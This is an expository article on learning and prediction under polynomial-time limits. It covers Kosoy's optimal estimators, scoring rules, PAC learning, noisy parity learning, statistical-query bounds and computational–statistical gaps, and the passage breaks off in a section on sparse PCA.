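# Learning and Prediction in Polynomial Time: What Time-Limited Estimators Can and Cannot Do

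## What it means to estimate under a time limit

A time-limited estimator is an algorithm that must answer a question with a number, usually a probability, within a fixed amount of computation. Its theory draws on statistics, the study of how much data a good prediction needs, and on computational complexity theory, the study of how many steps a problem takes. The ideal predictor in Bayesian statistics gives every hypothesis a prior probability, updates on all the evidence, and has no limit on computing time. Real predictors, human or mechanical, stop much sooner. Most of the field's results concern which properties of the ideal still hold when the predictor must finish in polynomial time, the standard model of feasible computation.

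### A bet on a number plate

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) motivates the subject with a bet. Two friends are walking through a city when a car passes with the number plate 7614829. One of them claims that the number is composite, meaning it has a factor other than 1 and itself, and offers to bet on it at ten to one. This friend is not good at mental arithmetic and has almost certainly never seen the car before, so the claim is a guess and is not evidence that the number is composite.

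The other friend can't test a seven-digit number for primality in the head either, but can estimate the chance that it is prime. By the prime number theorem, the share of primes among whole numbers close to N is about 1/ln N, which here is about 0.06. The number is odd, which doubles the chance, because half of all whole numbers are even and no even number this large is prime. It is not divisible by 3, which rules out a third of the remaining possibilities and multiplies the chance by 3/2. It is also not divisible by 5, which multiplies the chance by 5/4.

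0.06 × 2 × 3/2 × 5/4 = 0.225

That is Kosoy's figure of 22%. Without the early rounding of 1/ln N, which is closer to 0.063, the result is about 24%. At ten to one, the bet breaks even at a probability of one in eleven, so the second friend accepts. The second friend loses because 7614829 is not prime (it equals 271 × 28099).

The estimate was still good. Exactly 2,400,000 seven-digit numbers pass the three divisibility checks, and 586,081 of them, or 24%, are prime. Anyone who took the same bet on each of them would make a large profit.

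Kosoy points out that the estimate should depend on the time available, because more time allows division by more primes, until the answer is 0 or 1. Each prime that fails to divide the number raises the estimated chance that it is prime. Someone who had tried every prime up to 269 would have put that chance above 60%, and the next prime, 271, would have reduced it to 0. More computation improves estimates on average over many questions, but it can temporarily make the estimate for a particular number worse.

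### Missing information and missing computation

A player who doesn't know what a face-down playing card is lacks information, and has to look at the card because no amount of thought will reveal it. In the number plate example, someone who has seen the car already has all the information they need and could settle the question by thinking.

Classical Bayesian theory can represent uncertainty about a hidden card, but not about the result of a calculation. It treats probability as a degree of confidence and requires logically equivalent statements to have equal probabilities. For a reasoner who is certain of the rules of arithmetic, the false statement "7614829 is prime" is equivalent to "0 = 1", so it has probability 0 from the start. The digits determine the answer, and the theory ignores the computation needed to find it. Defining probability as a long-run frequency, as frequentists do,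 doesn't help, because this one number is either prime or not every time anyone checks.

Kosoy's optimal estimators assign probabilities to a whole family of questions at once, not to a question in isolation, according to *New paper*, the post in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced the work. The family needs a probability distribution, which fixes how often each question comes up. The 24% can therefore be understood as a frequency among seven-digit numbers that pass three checks.

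The choice also excludes some questions that look similar. A bet on whether 7614829 is prime can be settled within a known time by testing the number directly. A bet that no odd perfect number exists (a perfect number is the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3) has no such time limit, because a search might find a counterexample after any length of time and can never confirm that there isn't one. The standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute the claim that no infinite size lies strictly between those of the whole numbers and the real numbers, so a bet on it is even harder to settle. Kosoy doubts that probabilities for statements like the last two have a clear meaning, and leaves them to other approaches.

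### Scoring an estimate

An estimator is an algorithm that takes a question and returns a number, which we read as the expected value or the probability of the answer. For example, one estimator of whether a seven-digit number is prime returns 0 if the number is divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and 0.24 otherwise.

The usual measure of quality is the squared error, also known as the Brier score: the average of (estimate − truth)², where the truth counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better. Suppose that an event has probability p and the forecaster reports q. The expected squared error is

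p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster cannot change the last term, and the first is zero only when q = p, so the honest report is the best one. This is not true of the absolute difference between the estimate and the outcome, whose expected value is linear in q. With p = 0.24, the best report would be 0.

When the answer is a quantity rather than a yes or no, an estimator minimizes its expected squared error by reporting the mean. Every strictly convex function generates a scoring rule with this property, and squared error is the one generated by x², so Kosoy's claim that it is the only such rule for expected values in general is too strong. It is the simplest of them, and the proofs rely heavily on its geometry (least squares, right angles). It also penalizes false certainty lightly. An estimator that answers 0 when the truth is 1 receives a penalty of only 1, whereas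 the penalty under a logarithmic score would be infinite. Kosoy notes this but sets the logarithmic version aside because it brings other difficulties.

The Bayes-optimal prediction is the one with the least expected error given the available information, with no limit on computation. Suppose someone rolls a die and reveals only whether the result is even. The best estimate of the number is 4 if it is even and 3 if it is odd. These estimates have a mean squared error of about 2.67, compared with 2.92 for always guessing 3.5. In general, the predictor sees some part m(x) of the situation x and wants to know f(x). Of all functions of m(x), the conditional expectation of f(x) given m(x) has the least expected squared error.

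In the number plate example, the predictor is given the whole of x, so the Bayes-optimal prediction is f(x) itself and its error is zero. Kosoy also minimises error, but over algorithms that run in polynomial time instead of functions that depend only on m(x). An optimal polynomial-time estimator is, roughly, one that no other such algorithm beats by more than an asymptotically small amount.

A forecaster is calibrated if, among the cases given probability p, about a fraction p turn out true. In Kosoy's example, a guest assigns each of 60 people in a room a probability between 70% and 80% of being married; if the guest is calibrated, roughly 42 to 48 of them should be. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. An estimator that returns 6.5%, the overall share of primes, for every seven-digit number is perfectly calibrated, with a squared error of 0.061. The estimator that checks divisibility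 by 2, 3 and 5 is also calibrated, with an error of 0.049. A full primality test brings the error to 0. Squared error, unlike calibration, reflects how much each estimator has worked out about the individual number.

### Polynomial time and hard problems

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input's length (or of whatever parameter measures the resources). Schoolbook multiplication of two n-digit numbers does, since it takes about n² steps. Trial division up to the square root does not, and the number of divisions it needs grows from fewer than 2,800 for the number plate to around 10⁵⁰ for a hundred-digit number.

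The number plate fails as a formal example because cleverer tests decide primality in polynomial time, so a polynomial-time estimator could run one and answer 0 or 1. Kosoy concedes this in a footnote. The example would work under a tighter limit, such as the class NC, which contains the problems that many processors working in parallel can solve very quickly.

A problem is hard in the worst case if every fast algorithm fails on some inputs. It is hard on average, for a given distribution of inputs, if every fast algorithm fails on a substantial share of them. These two kinds of hardness can differ widely. Finding a factor of a random whole number is trivial half the time, because half of them are even, but no published method can factor the product of two random primes of several hundred digits each on an ordinary computer. The average case is what matters for an estimator, because its squared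 error is an average over the questions that come up.

Any program can store a finite list of answers in its code, so for inputs of one particular size, some longer program always does better. Estimators are therefore compared in the limit as a size parameter k grows. In these comparisons, "small" often means negligible. A function ε(k) is negligible if k^d · ε(k) tends to 0 for every fixed power d, so 2⁻ᵏ is negligible but k⁻¹⁰⁰ is not. The standard is this strict so that a negligible chance of success remains negligible after polynomially many attempts.

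Some results allow the algorithm advice, a string that depends only on the size parameters and whose preparation doesn't count toward the time limit. A printed table of logarithms is similar, since it is slow to compile but quick to consult. Kosoy interprets advice as slow preparation for a fast algorithm, but only when some algorithm can compute the string. The definition also permits uncomputable advice, such as a single bit for each k that records whether the k-th computer program ever halts, which no algorithm can compute for every k. MIRI describes algorithms with advice more loosely, as programs with infinitely long source code. Allowing advice widens the choice of estimators, but it also strengthens the competitors that an optimal estimator has to match.

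A one-way function is easy to compute, but no polynomial-time algorithm, even a randomized one, can invert it (find an input that produces a given output) on more than a negligible share of inputs. The textbook candidate is multiplying two random primes of equal length, where inverting means factoring the product.

A one-way function f can hide x as a whole while revealing some of its bits. For example, anyone given the product of two odd primes can tell that the last binary digit of each prime is 1. A hard-core predicate is a single bit that is easy to compute from x but that no polynomial-time algorithm can guess from f(x) with probability more than negligibly above 1/2. Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin showed how to get one from any one-way function. They publish f(x) together with a random string r of the same length as x. The hard-core bit is 1 if x has an odd number of 1s at the positions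 where r has a 1. If x = 1011 and r = 0110, the bits of x at those positions are 0 and 1, so the hard-core bit is 1.

This is a formal version of the number plate example. If f never maps two inputs to the same output, f(x) and r determine the bit, so a predictor with unlimited time has zero error. Kosoy proves that a polynomial-time estimator given the same information can do at most negligibly better than always answering 1/2, which has a squared error of 1/4.

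### Learning from examples

So far the estimator has only had to compute an answer from a question. A learner must also find the rule that connects them. In 1984 Leslie Valiant gave the standard definition of this task, known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The learner receives random, correctly labeled examples and must output a rule for labeling fresh examples from the same source. It must succeed for every distribution of examples and every true rule in a known class. "Approximately correct" means that the output rule mislabels at most a fraction ε of fresh examples, and "probably" means that this happens with probability at least 1 − δ, since any learner can draw an unrepresentative sample. For efficient learning, Valiant also required a running time polynomial in the size of the problem, 1/ε and 1/δ.

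The two requirements, enough data and enough time, come apart very easily. Take mushrooms with 20 yes-or-no traits, where the edible ones are those that satisfy some list of demands ("has gills, has no ring"). Each trait must be present, must be absent or doesn't matter, so there are 3²⁰ possible lists, about 3.5 billion. A rule that errs on more than a share ε of mushrooms agrees with m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). Add this up over all the rules in the class H, and the chance that any bad rule survives is below δ once

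m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With ε and δ both at 5%, 500 examples suffice, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules. But the argument guarantees only that any surviving rule is good, and the only way it offers to find one is to go through 3.5 billion candidates. This class has a shortcut, which is to start with all 40 possible demands, delete each one that some edible example violates, and keep the rest. Some other classes have no known shortcut.

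The discussion so far assumes that one rule in the class is exactly right, which is called the realizable setting. In the agnostic setting, the labels may not follow any rule in the class, and the learner only has to come within ε of the best rule available. Under standard bounds, the learner then needs about 20,000 mushrooms instead of 500, because the number grows with 1/ε² rather than 1/ε. That increase is manageable, but the shortcut no longer works, because a single edible example with odd traits can delete demands that the best rule needs. Kosoy constructs some of her estimators by agnostic learning, with short computer programs as the rules.

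### Hardness on assumption

Finding the list of demands with the fewest mistakes on a given sample is NP-hard. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time, and NP contains those for which a "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would give one for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP. Nearly all theorists believe that P differs from NP, but nobody has proved it.

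Most hardness results about learning and prediction depend on unproven assumptions, such as P ≠ NP. If P were equal to NP, and the rules in a class were short and easy to apply, a learner with enough data could always find a well-fitting rule quickly, because checking a proposed rule against the sample is fast. An unconditional proof that such a learner must be slow would therefore prove that P ≠ NP. Unconditional results do exist for some harder problems, such as deciding whether a program of length n halts within 2ⁿ steps, which provably takes more than polynomial time.

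The assumptions differ in strength. The weakest of the common ones is that P differs from NP, which concerns only the worst case. Kosoy's result about the hard-core bit needs the stronger assumption that one-way functions exist. Their existence implies that P differs from NP, but no one has proved the converse. Russell Impagliazzo used the name Heuristica for a possible world in which NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average, and one-way functions would not exist there. Theorists consider such a world unlikely but cannot rule it out.

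When a general assumption such as P ≠ NP is not enough to prove that a learning task is hard, researchers assume that a particular problem is hard, such as factoring or recovering a hidden rule from noisy examples. The proof usually includes a procedure that would turn any fast learner into a fast algorithm for that problem. The evidence that the task is hard is then that people have tried and failed to find such an algorithm, and for factoring they have been trying for a long time. Such an assumption is still less secure than P ≠ NP, because a fast algorithm for that one problem would make it false without refuting the general assumptions.

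## Noisy parities: enough data, no known fast learner

Learning parity with noise is the standard example of a learning problem with plenty of data and no known fast algorithm. The learner sees random strings of n bits, each with a label that depends on a secret subset S of the n positions. The label is 1 if the string has an odd number of 1s at the positions in S, and 0 otherwise, which is the same rule as for the hard-core bit. Before the learner sees a label, noise flips it independently with probability η, the noise rate, which is below 1/2. The learner has to find S, or at least predict the labels of new strings.

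### Elimination with and without noise

Without noise, a learner can find S by solving linear equations. Let sᵢ be 1 if position i belongs to S and 0 if it doesn't. Each example gives a linear equation in these n unknowns, with addition modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0. For instance, the string 1011 with label 0 gives s₁ + s₃ + s₄ = 0. Given n independent equations, Gaussian elimination adds them together until each contains a single unknown. This takes about n³ steps, or around a million for n = 100. About n + 10 random examples almost always include n independent equations.

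Noise breaks this method because every addition combines the errors in the labels. A sum of labels is right only if an even number of them are wrong. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, show that a sum of s labels is right with probability

1/2 + (1 − 2η)ˢ/2.

Elimination typically adds together about 50 equations to isolate one of 100 unknowns. At η = 0.1, the resulting value is correct with probability 0.500007.

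### How much data is enough

The data still determine S. With n = 100 and η = 0.1, the true parity agrees with each label with probability 0.9. Every other parity agrees with probability 0.5, because two different parities give the same answer on exactly half of all strings. A learner with unlimited time can therefore try every subset and accept the one whose parity agrees with at least 70% of the labels.

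Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that an average strays far from its expected value. After m examples, any given subset lands on the wrong side of the 70% threshold with probability at most e^(−2m × 0.2²), or e^(−0.08m). There are 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, so the chance that any of them does so is at most 2¹⁰⁰ × e^(−0.08m). This falls to 1% at

m = (100 ln 2 + ln 100) / 0.08 ≈ 924.

So 924 examples are enough for 99% confidence. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and a machine that checked 10¹⁸ per second would need about 40,000 years to check them all.

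This particular case can be solved much faster than by exhaustive search. A batch of 100 examples contains no flipped label with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. A learner can keep picking batches at random from the 924 examples, run elimination on each, and test the answer against the other examples. It finds S after a few hundred thousand attempts, which an ordinary computer can make in minutes. This method becomes impractical as n grows. For n = 1000, about 8,700 examples determine S, but only one batch in 6 × 10⁴⁵ is free of errors. Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, put the running time of the best methods that work with few examples at 2^O(ηn), where O( ) hides a constant factor. This is still exponential in n at any fixed noise rate η.

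The difference in computing time also affects prediction error. Someone who knows S can predict a new noisy label by answering 0.9 when the parity is 1 and 0.1 when it is 0. The average squared error is then η(1 − η) = 0.09, and no predictor can do better because the flips are random. Always answering 1/2 gives 0.25, as before.

The usual hardness assumption is that no polynomial-time algorithm finds S with more than negligible probability. If it holds, no polynomial-time learner gets an expected error noticeably below 0.25. Aggarwal and colleagues cite proofs that finding S is equivalent to telling noisy parity labels from pure coin flips, which seems easier. A learner with an error of 0.24 on noisy parities could tell them apart by training on some of the examples and predicting the rest. An average error clearly below 0.25 would point to parity labels, because no predictor has an expected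 error below 0.25 on coin flips. Under the assumption, then, a polynomial-time learner can't do noticeably better than the constant estimate 1/2, as with the hard-core bit.

### Adding fewer labels

Blum and colleagues still use elimination, but they add far fewer labels together, which requires many more examples. They cut each string into *a* blocks of *b* bits, so that *n* = *ab*, and proceed as follows.

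1. Draw a × 2ᵇ examples and group them by their last block. There are at most 2ᵇ groups.
2. In each group, pick one example at random, add it (string and label) to every other member, and discard it. Members of a group share the same last block, so the sums have only 0s there. This step uses up at most 2ᵇ examples.
3. Do the same with the next block to the left, and continue until only the first block can contain 1s. At least 2ᵇ sums remain, and each is equally likely to be any of the 2ᵇ possible strings.
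4. Look for the string 100…0, which is present with a probability of about 63%. Its label is an estimate of s₁. If it is missing, start again with new examples.
5. Repeat with new examples and take a majority vote. Then shift the positions and find s₂, s₃ and the rest in the same way.

The choice of which examples to add never depends on the labels, so the errors in a sum are still independent and the formula above applies. Each round doubles the number of original labels in a sum, and the final estimate combines at most 2^(a−1) of them. For n = 100, four blocks of 25 bits give sums of eight labels. At η = 0.1 such a sum is right 58% of the time, and about 650 votes for each position give 99% confidence in all of S. Each run uses 134 million examples, so the total for all 100 positions is around 10¹³. That is far less than 2¹⁰⁰, although searching for an error-free batch takes much less computation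 than either when n = 100.

For large n, the algorithm uses about ½ log₂ n blocks of b = 2n/log₂ n bits each. The final sum contains about √n/2 labels, and the number of votes grows as 2^O(√n), which is much smaller than 2ᵇ. The time and the number of examples are both 2^O(n/log n). This is faster than every method whose exponent is proportional to n, but the exponent is smaller only by a factor of log n.

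Few learners could collect 2^O(n/log n) examples. Vadim Lyubashevsky later reduced the number to n^(1+γ), for any small constant γ > 0, but this increased the running time to 2^O(n/log log n). His method, as described in *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (Kothari, Lin and Manohar, 2026), makes synthetic examples by adding together random groups of about n/log n real ones, then runs the block algorithm on them. Synthetic labels are much noisier than real ones, so the algorithm can add only a few of them together. It therefore has to use fewer, longer blocks, about log log n of them. Other learning problems allow similar trade-offs between data and time.

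| Method | Examples | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination (no noise) | about n | about n³ |
| Exhaustive search | proportional to n | 2ⁿ |
| Search for an error-free batch | proportional to n | 2^O(ηn) |
| Lyubashevsky | n^(1+γ) | 2^O(n/log log n) |
| Blum, Kalai and Wasserman | 2^O(n/log n) | 2^O(n/log n) |

According to Kothari and colleagues, nobody has improved on the last two rows in more than 20 years.

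### Learning from averages

The one unconditional lower bound for parities applies to learners that never see individual examples. In the statistical-query model, which Michael Kearns introduced, a learner names a function of a string and its label and receives its average value to within a tolerance τ. A learner with real data can estimate such an average from about 1/τ² examples. Kearns wanted a general way to make learners robust to noise. Random label flips change the averages predictably, so the learner can correct for them, and any efficient statistical-query algorithm therefore also works on noisy labels.

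Such learners fail on parities because different parities are uncorrelated. If the label y is +1 or −1, any query can be written as g(x) + y × h(x). Only the second term depends on S, and its average is the correlation between h and the true parity. If the query's values lie between −1 and 1, the squares of h's correlations with all 2ⁿ parities add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation above τ. If the true parity is not among them, the average of g alone is an acceptable answer, and the learner can use it only to rule out those few parities.

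Each query therefore tests at most 1/τ² subsets, so a learner needs on the order of τ²2ⁿ queries. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also uses this counting argument. For n = 100 and a tolerance of 0.001, which takes about a million examples to achieve, one query tests at most a million of the 10³⁰ subsets. The bound requires no assumption such as P ≠ NP, because it restricts the information the learner receives, not its computing time.

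The bound covers a large share of practical methods. Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters in the direction that reduces its average error, and it computes that direction by averaging over examples. Blum and colleagues note that many other learning algorithms can also be written in terms of such averages.

Elimination cannot be done with ordinary statistical queries, because it depends on exact relations between individual strings, and these disappear in an average over single examples. Queries about n examples at a time would be enough to imitate it. However, Blum and colleagues prove that if queries about O(log n) examples at a time let a learner do noticeably better than guessing, ordinary queries do too.

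Their block algorithm is also outside the statistical-query model. When S lies within the first log n × log log n positions, up to a constant factor, the algorithm finds S from noisy labels in polynomial time, which no statistical-query learner can do. *Near-Optimal Time-Sparsity Trade-Offs for Solving Noisy Linear Equations* (2024) points out that the block algorithm also beats the statistical-query bound for parities on all n bits, which is exponential in n. So the bound is good evidence that gradient methods will fail on large parities, but only weak evidence that every fast method will.

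### Neural networks on sparse parities

If S has only k positions, there are roughly nᵏ candidates, and the statistical-query bound drops to T/τ² of order nᵏ. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) tested how close ordinary training comes to this limit. They trained small networks on fresh random strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits, with 2, 3 or 4 positions in S and no noise in the labels. The 15 main designs included standard two-layer networks with 10 to 1,000 hidden units and single neurons with unusual response functions. For every combination of design, batch size (from 1 to 1,024), starting distribution and error measure, at least one of four learning rates led to 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 trials. Transformers also succeeded, but less reliably. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k.

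In most runs the accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose abruptly. The timing doesn't fit a network that guesses at random until it happens on S, although the abrupt rise might suggest one. Random guesses are as likely to succeed at the start as at any later step, yet none of a million runs finished early. A wider network would also amount to more guesses at once, but making the network far wider didn't speed up training in proportion.

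The paper attributes the success to a small bias in the gradient. For a simple neuron whose weights all start at 1, the average gradient is slightly larger at the positions in S than elsewhere. The gap is about n^(−(k−1)/2), so averaging over roughly n^(k−1) examples is enough to detect it. Training accumulates this signal in the weights long before the accuracy changes.

Other methods solve these instances easily. Thirty bits have only 27,405 subsets of size 4, and elimination solves the noiseless problem almost at once. But the networks came near the statistical-query limit without any built-in preference for small subsets. Some also learned from noisy labels, which is evidence that they were not performing elimination. The favorable scaling did not last, because the exponent grew on longer strings.

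For large subsets, the statistical-query bound does not fully explain why gradient descent fails, as Shoshani and Shamir (2025) point out in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*. The bound lets an adversary choose the errors in the averages, and it shows only that every algorithm fails on some parity, not that a particular one, such as the parity of all n bits, is hard. A network with one hidden layer of |S| + 1 standard units can compute the parity on S exactly. But Shoshani and Shamir prove, for each fixed parity, that if gradient descent starts from ordinary random weights and adds some random noise at each step, the network's correlation with the parity almost certainly stays below e^(−|S|/18), unless the width, the number of steps or some other setting is exponentially large in |S|.

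No such theorem can hold for every network. Shoshani and Shamir cite earlier work in which gradient descent learns any parity when the network is specially built to carry out elimination. An algorithm that always outputs one fixed parity also trivially learns that parity.

*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) shows that wider networks can learn parities from less precise gradients. A network with about n^(k−1) hidden units can identify any k-position parity from a single round of gradients, even if each gradient is only accurate to within a constant. Each unit has n incoming weights, so that round contains about nᵏ averages, as the statistical-query bound requires. A single neuron can also identify the parity in one round, but only if its gradient error is smaller than a gap that depends on n and k.

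Hints also make parities easier to learn. In *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), revealing one intermediate bit turns a three-bit parity into a two-bit one, and the number of samples needed then grows roughly in proportion to input length.

### The standing of the assumption

For noisy sparse parities, checking every subset takes about (n/k)ᵏ steps. *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise* (Chen, 2024) reports that earlier improvements still needed at least about (n/k)^(k/2) steps, and gives an algorithm that takes about (ηn/k)ᵏ, which is faster when the noise rate η is low. All these running times have exponents proportional to k, and *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition* (2025) confirms that no known algorithm does fundamentally better.

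For general parities, *Near-Optimal Time-Sparsity Trade-Offs* distinguishes several strengths of the hardness assumption. The strongest rules out any running time of 2^o(n/log n), where the exponent grows more slowly than n/log n, so it implies that the block algorithm is essentially optimal. The weakest rules out only running times up to 2^((log n)^(1+c)) for some constant c > 0. This bound is still more than polynomial, so even the weakest version is enough to imply that fast learners can't beat the constant 1/2.

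Kothari and colleagues show why the strongest version would be hard to support with the usual evidence. They study the reverse task: given strings with coin-flip labels, certify that no parity agrees with noticeably more than half of the labels. Their algorithm does this in time 2^O(n/log n). Theorists often judge the difficulty of such tasks by the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a powerful family of optimization methods that become slower at each level. Kothari and colleagues prove that, on a variant with somewhat sparser strings, this hierarchy fails up to a level proportional to n, which usually means a running time exponential in n. Their own algorithm succeeds on the same variant, so the hierarchy, like statistical queries, overestimates the problem's difficulty.

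Nobody has derived the assumption from P ≠ NP. With enough noise, the worst-case version is NP-hard, but the assumption concerns random strings. The related problem of learning with errors, which uses arithmetic modulo a larger number, has better support because an algorithm for random instances would also solve worst-case problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). For noisy parities, earlier results of this kind give hardness only at noise rates extremely close to 1/2. Public-key encryption based on noisy parities needs hardness at much lower rates, around 1/√n if the attacker has polynomial time.

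Aggarwal and colleagues reach those lower rates with a new assumption. The strings in a sample define an error-correcting code, and finding S means decoding a corrupted message in that code. They prove that a fast learner for random strings would yield two fast algorithms such that, for every code, at least one succeeds. The first decodes the code from random errors, and the second distinguishes corrupted messages in a companion code, called the dual, from random strings. If no pair of fast algorithms can do this for every code, noisy parities are hard to learn at rates as low as 1/√n. Aggarwal and colleagues know of no earlier study of this combined assumption, so it has not yet withstood decades of attacks, as the assumption about noisy parities itself has.

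## Problems where extra data or a larger hypothesis class saves time

No known algorithm learns noisy parities in polynomial time, however many examples it draws. Some other problems become easy when the learner has more examples than it strictly needs, or may choose its answer from a larger class of rules. A computational–statistical gap exists when fast algorithms need more data than would suffice without a time limit. Establishing a gap requires a proof, under some hardness assumption, that every fast algorithm needs the extra data, including those not yet discovered.

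### An OR of three ANDs

Take the mushrooms with 20 traits again, but suppose that there are three edible kinds, each with its own list of demands. A mushroom is edible if it meets every demand on at least one list. Such a rule is a 3-term DNF formula (DNF stands for disjunctive normal form), an OR of three ANDs. There are 3⁶⁰ ways to write the three lists, or about 4 × 10²⁸. With an error of 0.1 and 99% confidence, the earlier bound for a finite class gives

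(60 ln 3 + ln 100) / 0.1 ≈ 705.

About 700 examples are therefore enough if the learner can find three lists that fit them. Pitt and Valiant proved in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* (1988) that this search is NP-hard.

Their proof uses graph coloring. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined in pairs by edges. It is NP-hard to decide whether three colors are enough to color the vertices so that no edge joins two of the same color. Given a graph, invent a mushroom trait for each vertex and write down these examples:

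- for each vertex, an edible mushroom that lacks only that vertex's trait;
- for each edge, an inedible mushroom that lacks only the traits of its two ends.

A valid coloring gives three lists that fit. The list for red requires every trait except those of the red vertices, and likewise for the other colors. Each edible mushroom meets the list for its vertex's color. An inedible mushroom could meet a list only if both ends of its edge had the list's color, which a valid coloring rules out.

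Conversely, three lists that fit give a valid coloring. Each vertex gets the color of a list that its edible mushroom meets. If two vertices share a list, that list can't mention either of their traits, because each of the two mushrooms has the trait that the other lacks. A mushroom that lacks both traits would then also meet the list, so no edge can join the two vertices.

A fast learner for 3-term DNF formulas would therefore solve the coloring problem if its examples were drawn from this collection and ε were set too low to allow even one mistake. Since learners may use random numbers, no such learner exists unless RP = NP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast randomized algorithm can solve without ever wrongly answering yes, and theorists doubt that it equals NP for much the same reasons that they doubt P = NP. More data would not help, because the whole collection is known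 from the start and the hard part is fitting a formula to it. Allowing a few extra terms doesn't always help either. Pitt and Valiant show that, for k of 4 or more, learning k-term formulas remains hard even if the learner may answer with 2k − 3 terms.

The same paper describes a workaround, which Pitt and Valiant credit to Ravi Boppana. One can multiply out an OR of ANDs like brackets in algebra. The rule (a AND b) OR (c AND d) OR (e AND f) is equivalent to an AND of eight clauses such as (a OR c OR e), one for each way to pick one demand from each of the three ANDs. The result is a 3-CNF formula, an AND of clauses with at most three demands each.

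With 20 traits there are only 9,920 different clauses, so the shortcut for a single list of demands also works for clauses. The learner never deletes a clause of the true rule, so the rule it learns never classifies an inedible mushroom as edible.

A proper learner must answer with a rule from the class it is learning, while an improper learner may answer with any rule it can evaluate quickly, at the extreme any short, fast program. For example, 3-term DNF formulas are hard to learn properly but easy to learn improperly. Pitt and Valiant found the same contrast for rules such as "has at least 5 of these 12 features", which are hard to learn properly but can be learned quickly if the learner may give the features unequal weights. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) concludes from the DNF example that insisting on a readable rule can make a feasible learning task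 infeasible.

The larger class also has a price in examples. The standard count treats every ordered choice of three demands as a separate clause, which gives 40³ = 64,000 clauses. Each is either in the formula or not, so the bound becomes

(64,000 ln 2 + ln 100) / 0.1 ≈ 440,000.

Counting only the 9,920 different clauses reduces the bound for the large class to about 69,000. In general, the bound grows in proportion to n for the small class and n³ for the large class.

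These figures are upper bounds on the number of examples needed, so a better fast learner might succeed with far fewer. The NP-hardness result doesn't exclude this, because it applies only to proper learners. Nobody seems to have proved that fast improper learners need many more than 700 examples here. *More data speeds up training time in learning halfspaces over sparse vectors* (Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz, 2013) proves such a gap for a different problem and presents it as the first for any natural task of learning from labeled examples.

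### Halfspaces over sparse vectors

A halfspace is a rule that multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and answers yes if the sum exceeds a threshold. Daniely and colleagues consider inputs with n features, each equal to −1, 0 or 1, with at most three nonzero. Search queries are roughly like this, since each contains only a few of all English words. The setting is agnostic, so no halfspace needs to fit the labels perfectly, and the learner may be improper.

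Without a time limit, a number of examples proportional to n/ε² is enough. There are too many possible weights to count the rules, so the bound uses the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension instead of ln |H|. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way, and for these halfspaces it is n + 1.

A fast learner can ignore halfspaces and keep a table of the most frequent label for each possible input. There are only on the order of n³ inputs, so this takes about n³/ε² examples. Daniely and colleagues give a better algorithm that needs about n²/ε², up to logarithmic factors. For n = 1,000, that is still roughly 1,000 times the number that suffices without a time limit. If at most two features are nonzero, a fast learner needs only about n log³ n/ε² examples, which is almost as few as without a time limit.

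The proof that a gap exists for three features depends on an assumption by Uriel Feige about random formulas. Each formula consists of random clauses over n yes-or-no variables, and each clause is an OR of three variables or their negations. With 6n clauses or more, almost certainly no assignment satisfies them all, but this is hard to confirm for a particular formula. Feige conjectured in 2002 that, when the number of clauses is a large constant times n, no fast algorithm can label nearly all random formulas typical while reliably flagging every formula in which some assignment satisfies almost all the clauses.

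Feige also showed that a similar assumption follows for formulas whose clauses require at least two of their three parts to be true. Under this assumption, it is hard to tell random formulas of this kind from those in which some assignment satisfies nearly three quarters of the clauses. Daniely and colleagues turn each clause into two examples. The first is a vector with 1 for each plain variable in the clause and −1 for each negated one, and it is labeled yes. The second has the opposite signs and is labeled no. An assignment then becomes a halfspace with weights of 1 and −1, which labels both examples correctly if and only if the assignment satisfies the clause.

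If some assignment satisfies nearly three quarters of the clauses, a good learner must get its error down to about 1/4. In a random formula the labels are random, because reversing all the signs in a clause swaps its two labels. A learner that has seen few of the clauses is therefore wrong about half the time on the rest, whatever kind of rule it uses. We could then use its error rate to distinguish the two kinds of formula, which contradicts the assumption.

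This argument works only if the formula has many more clauses than the learner has examples, since otherwise the learner could memorize the clauses. It therefore rules out fast learning from about n/ε² examples but not from n²/ε². Known algorithms can handle random formulas with about n^1.5 clauses. If they can't handle noticeably fewer, which is a stronger assumption than Feige's, then the number of examples a fast learner needs for a fixed ε is between about n^1.5 and n².

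Earlier gaps of this kind came from classes built from one-way functions, and Daniely and colleagues consider those classes too artificial to be of practical interest. Their own result concerns a more natural problem, but it depends on Feige's assumption, which nobody has derived from P ≠ NP.

### Sparse components and planted cliques

Principal component analysis finds the direction in which data vary most. In the sparse version, this direction involves only a few of the measurements, as when 50 out of 10,000 genes vary together across patients. *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA* (Berthet and Rigollet, 2013) studies how to detect such a direction. A test must decide from n observations, with d measurements each, whether the variance is 1 in every direction or 1 + θ in one direction that involves at most k measurements.

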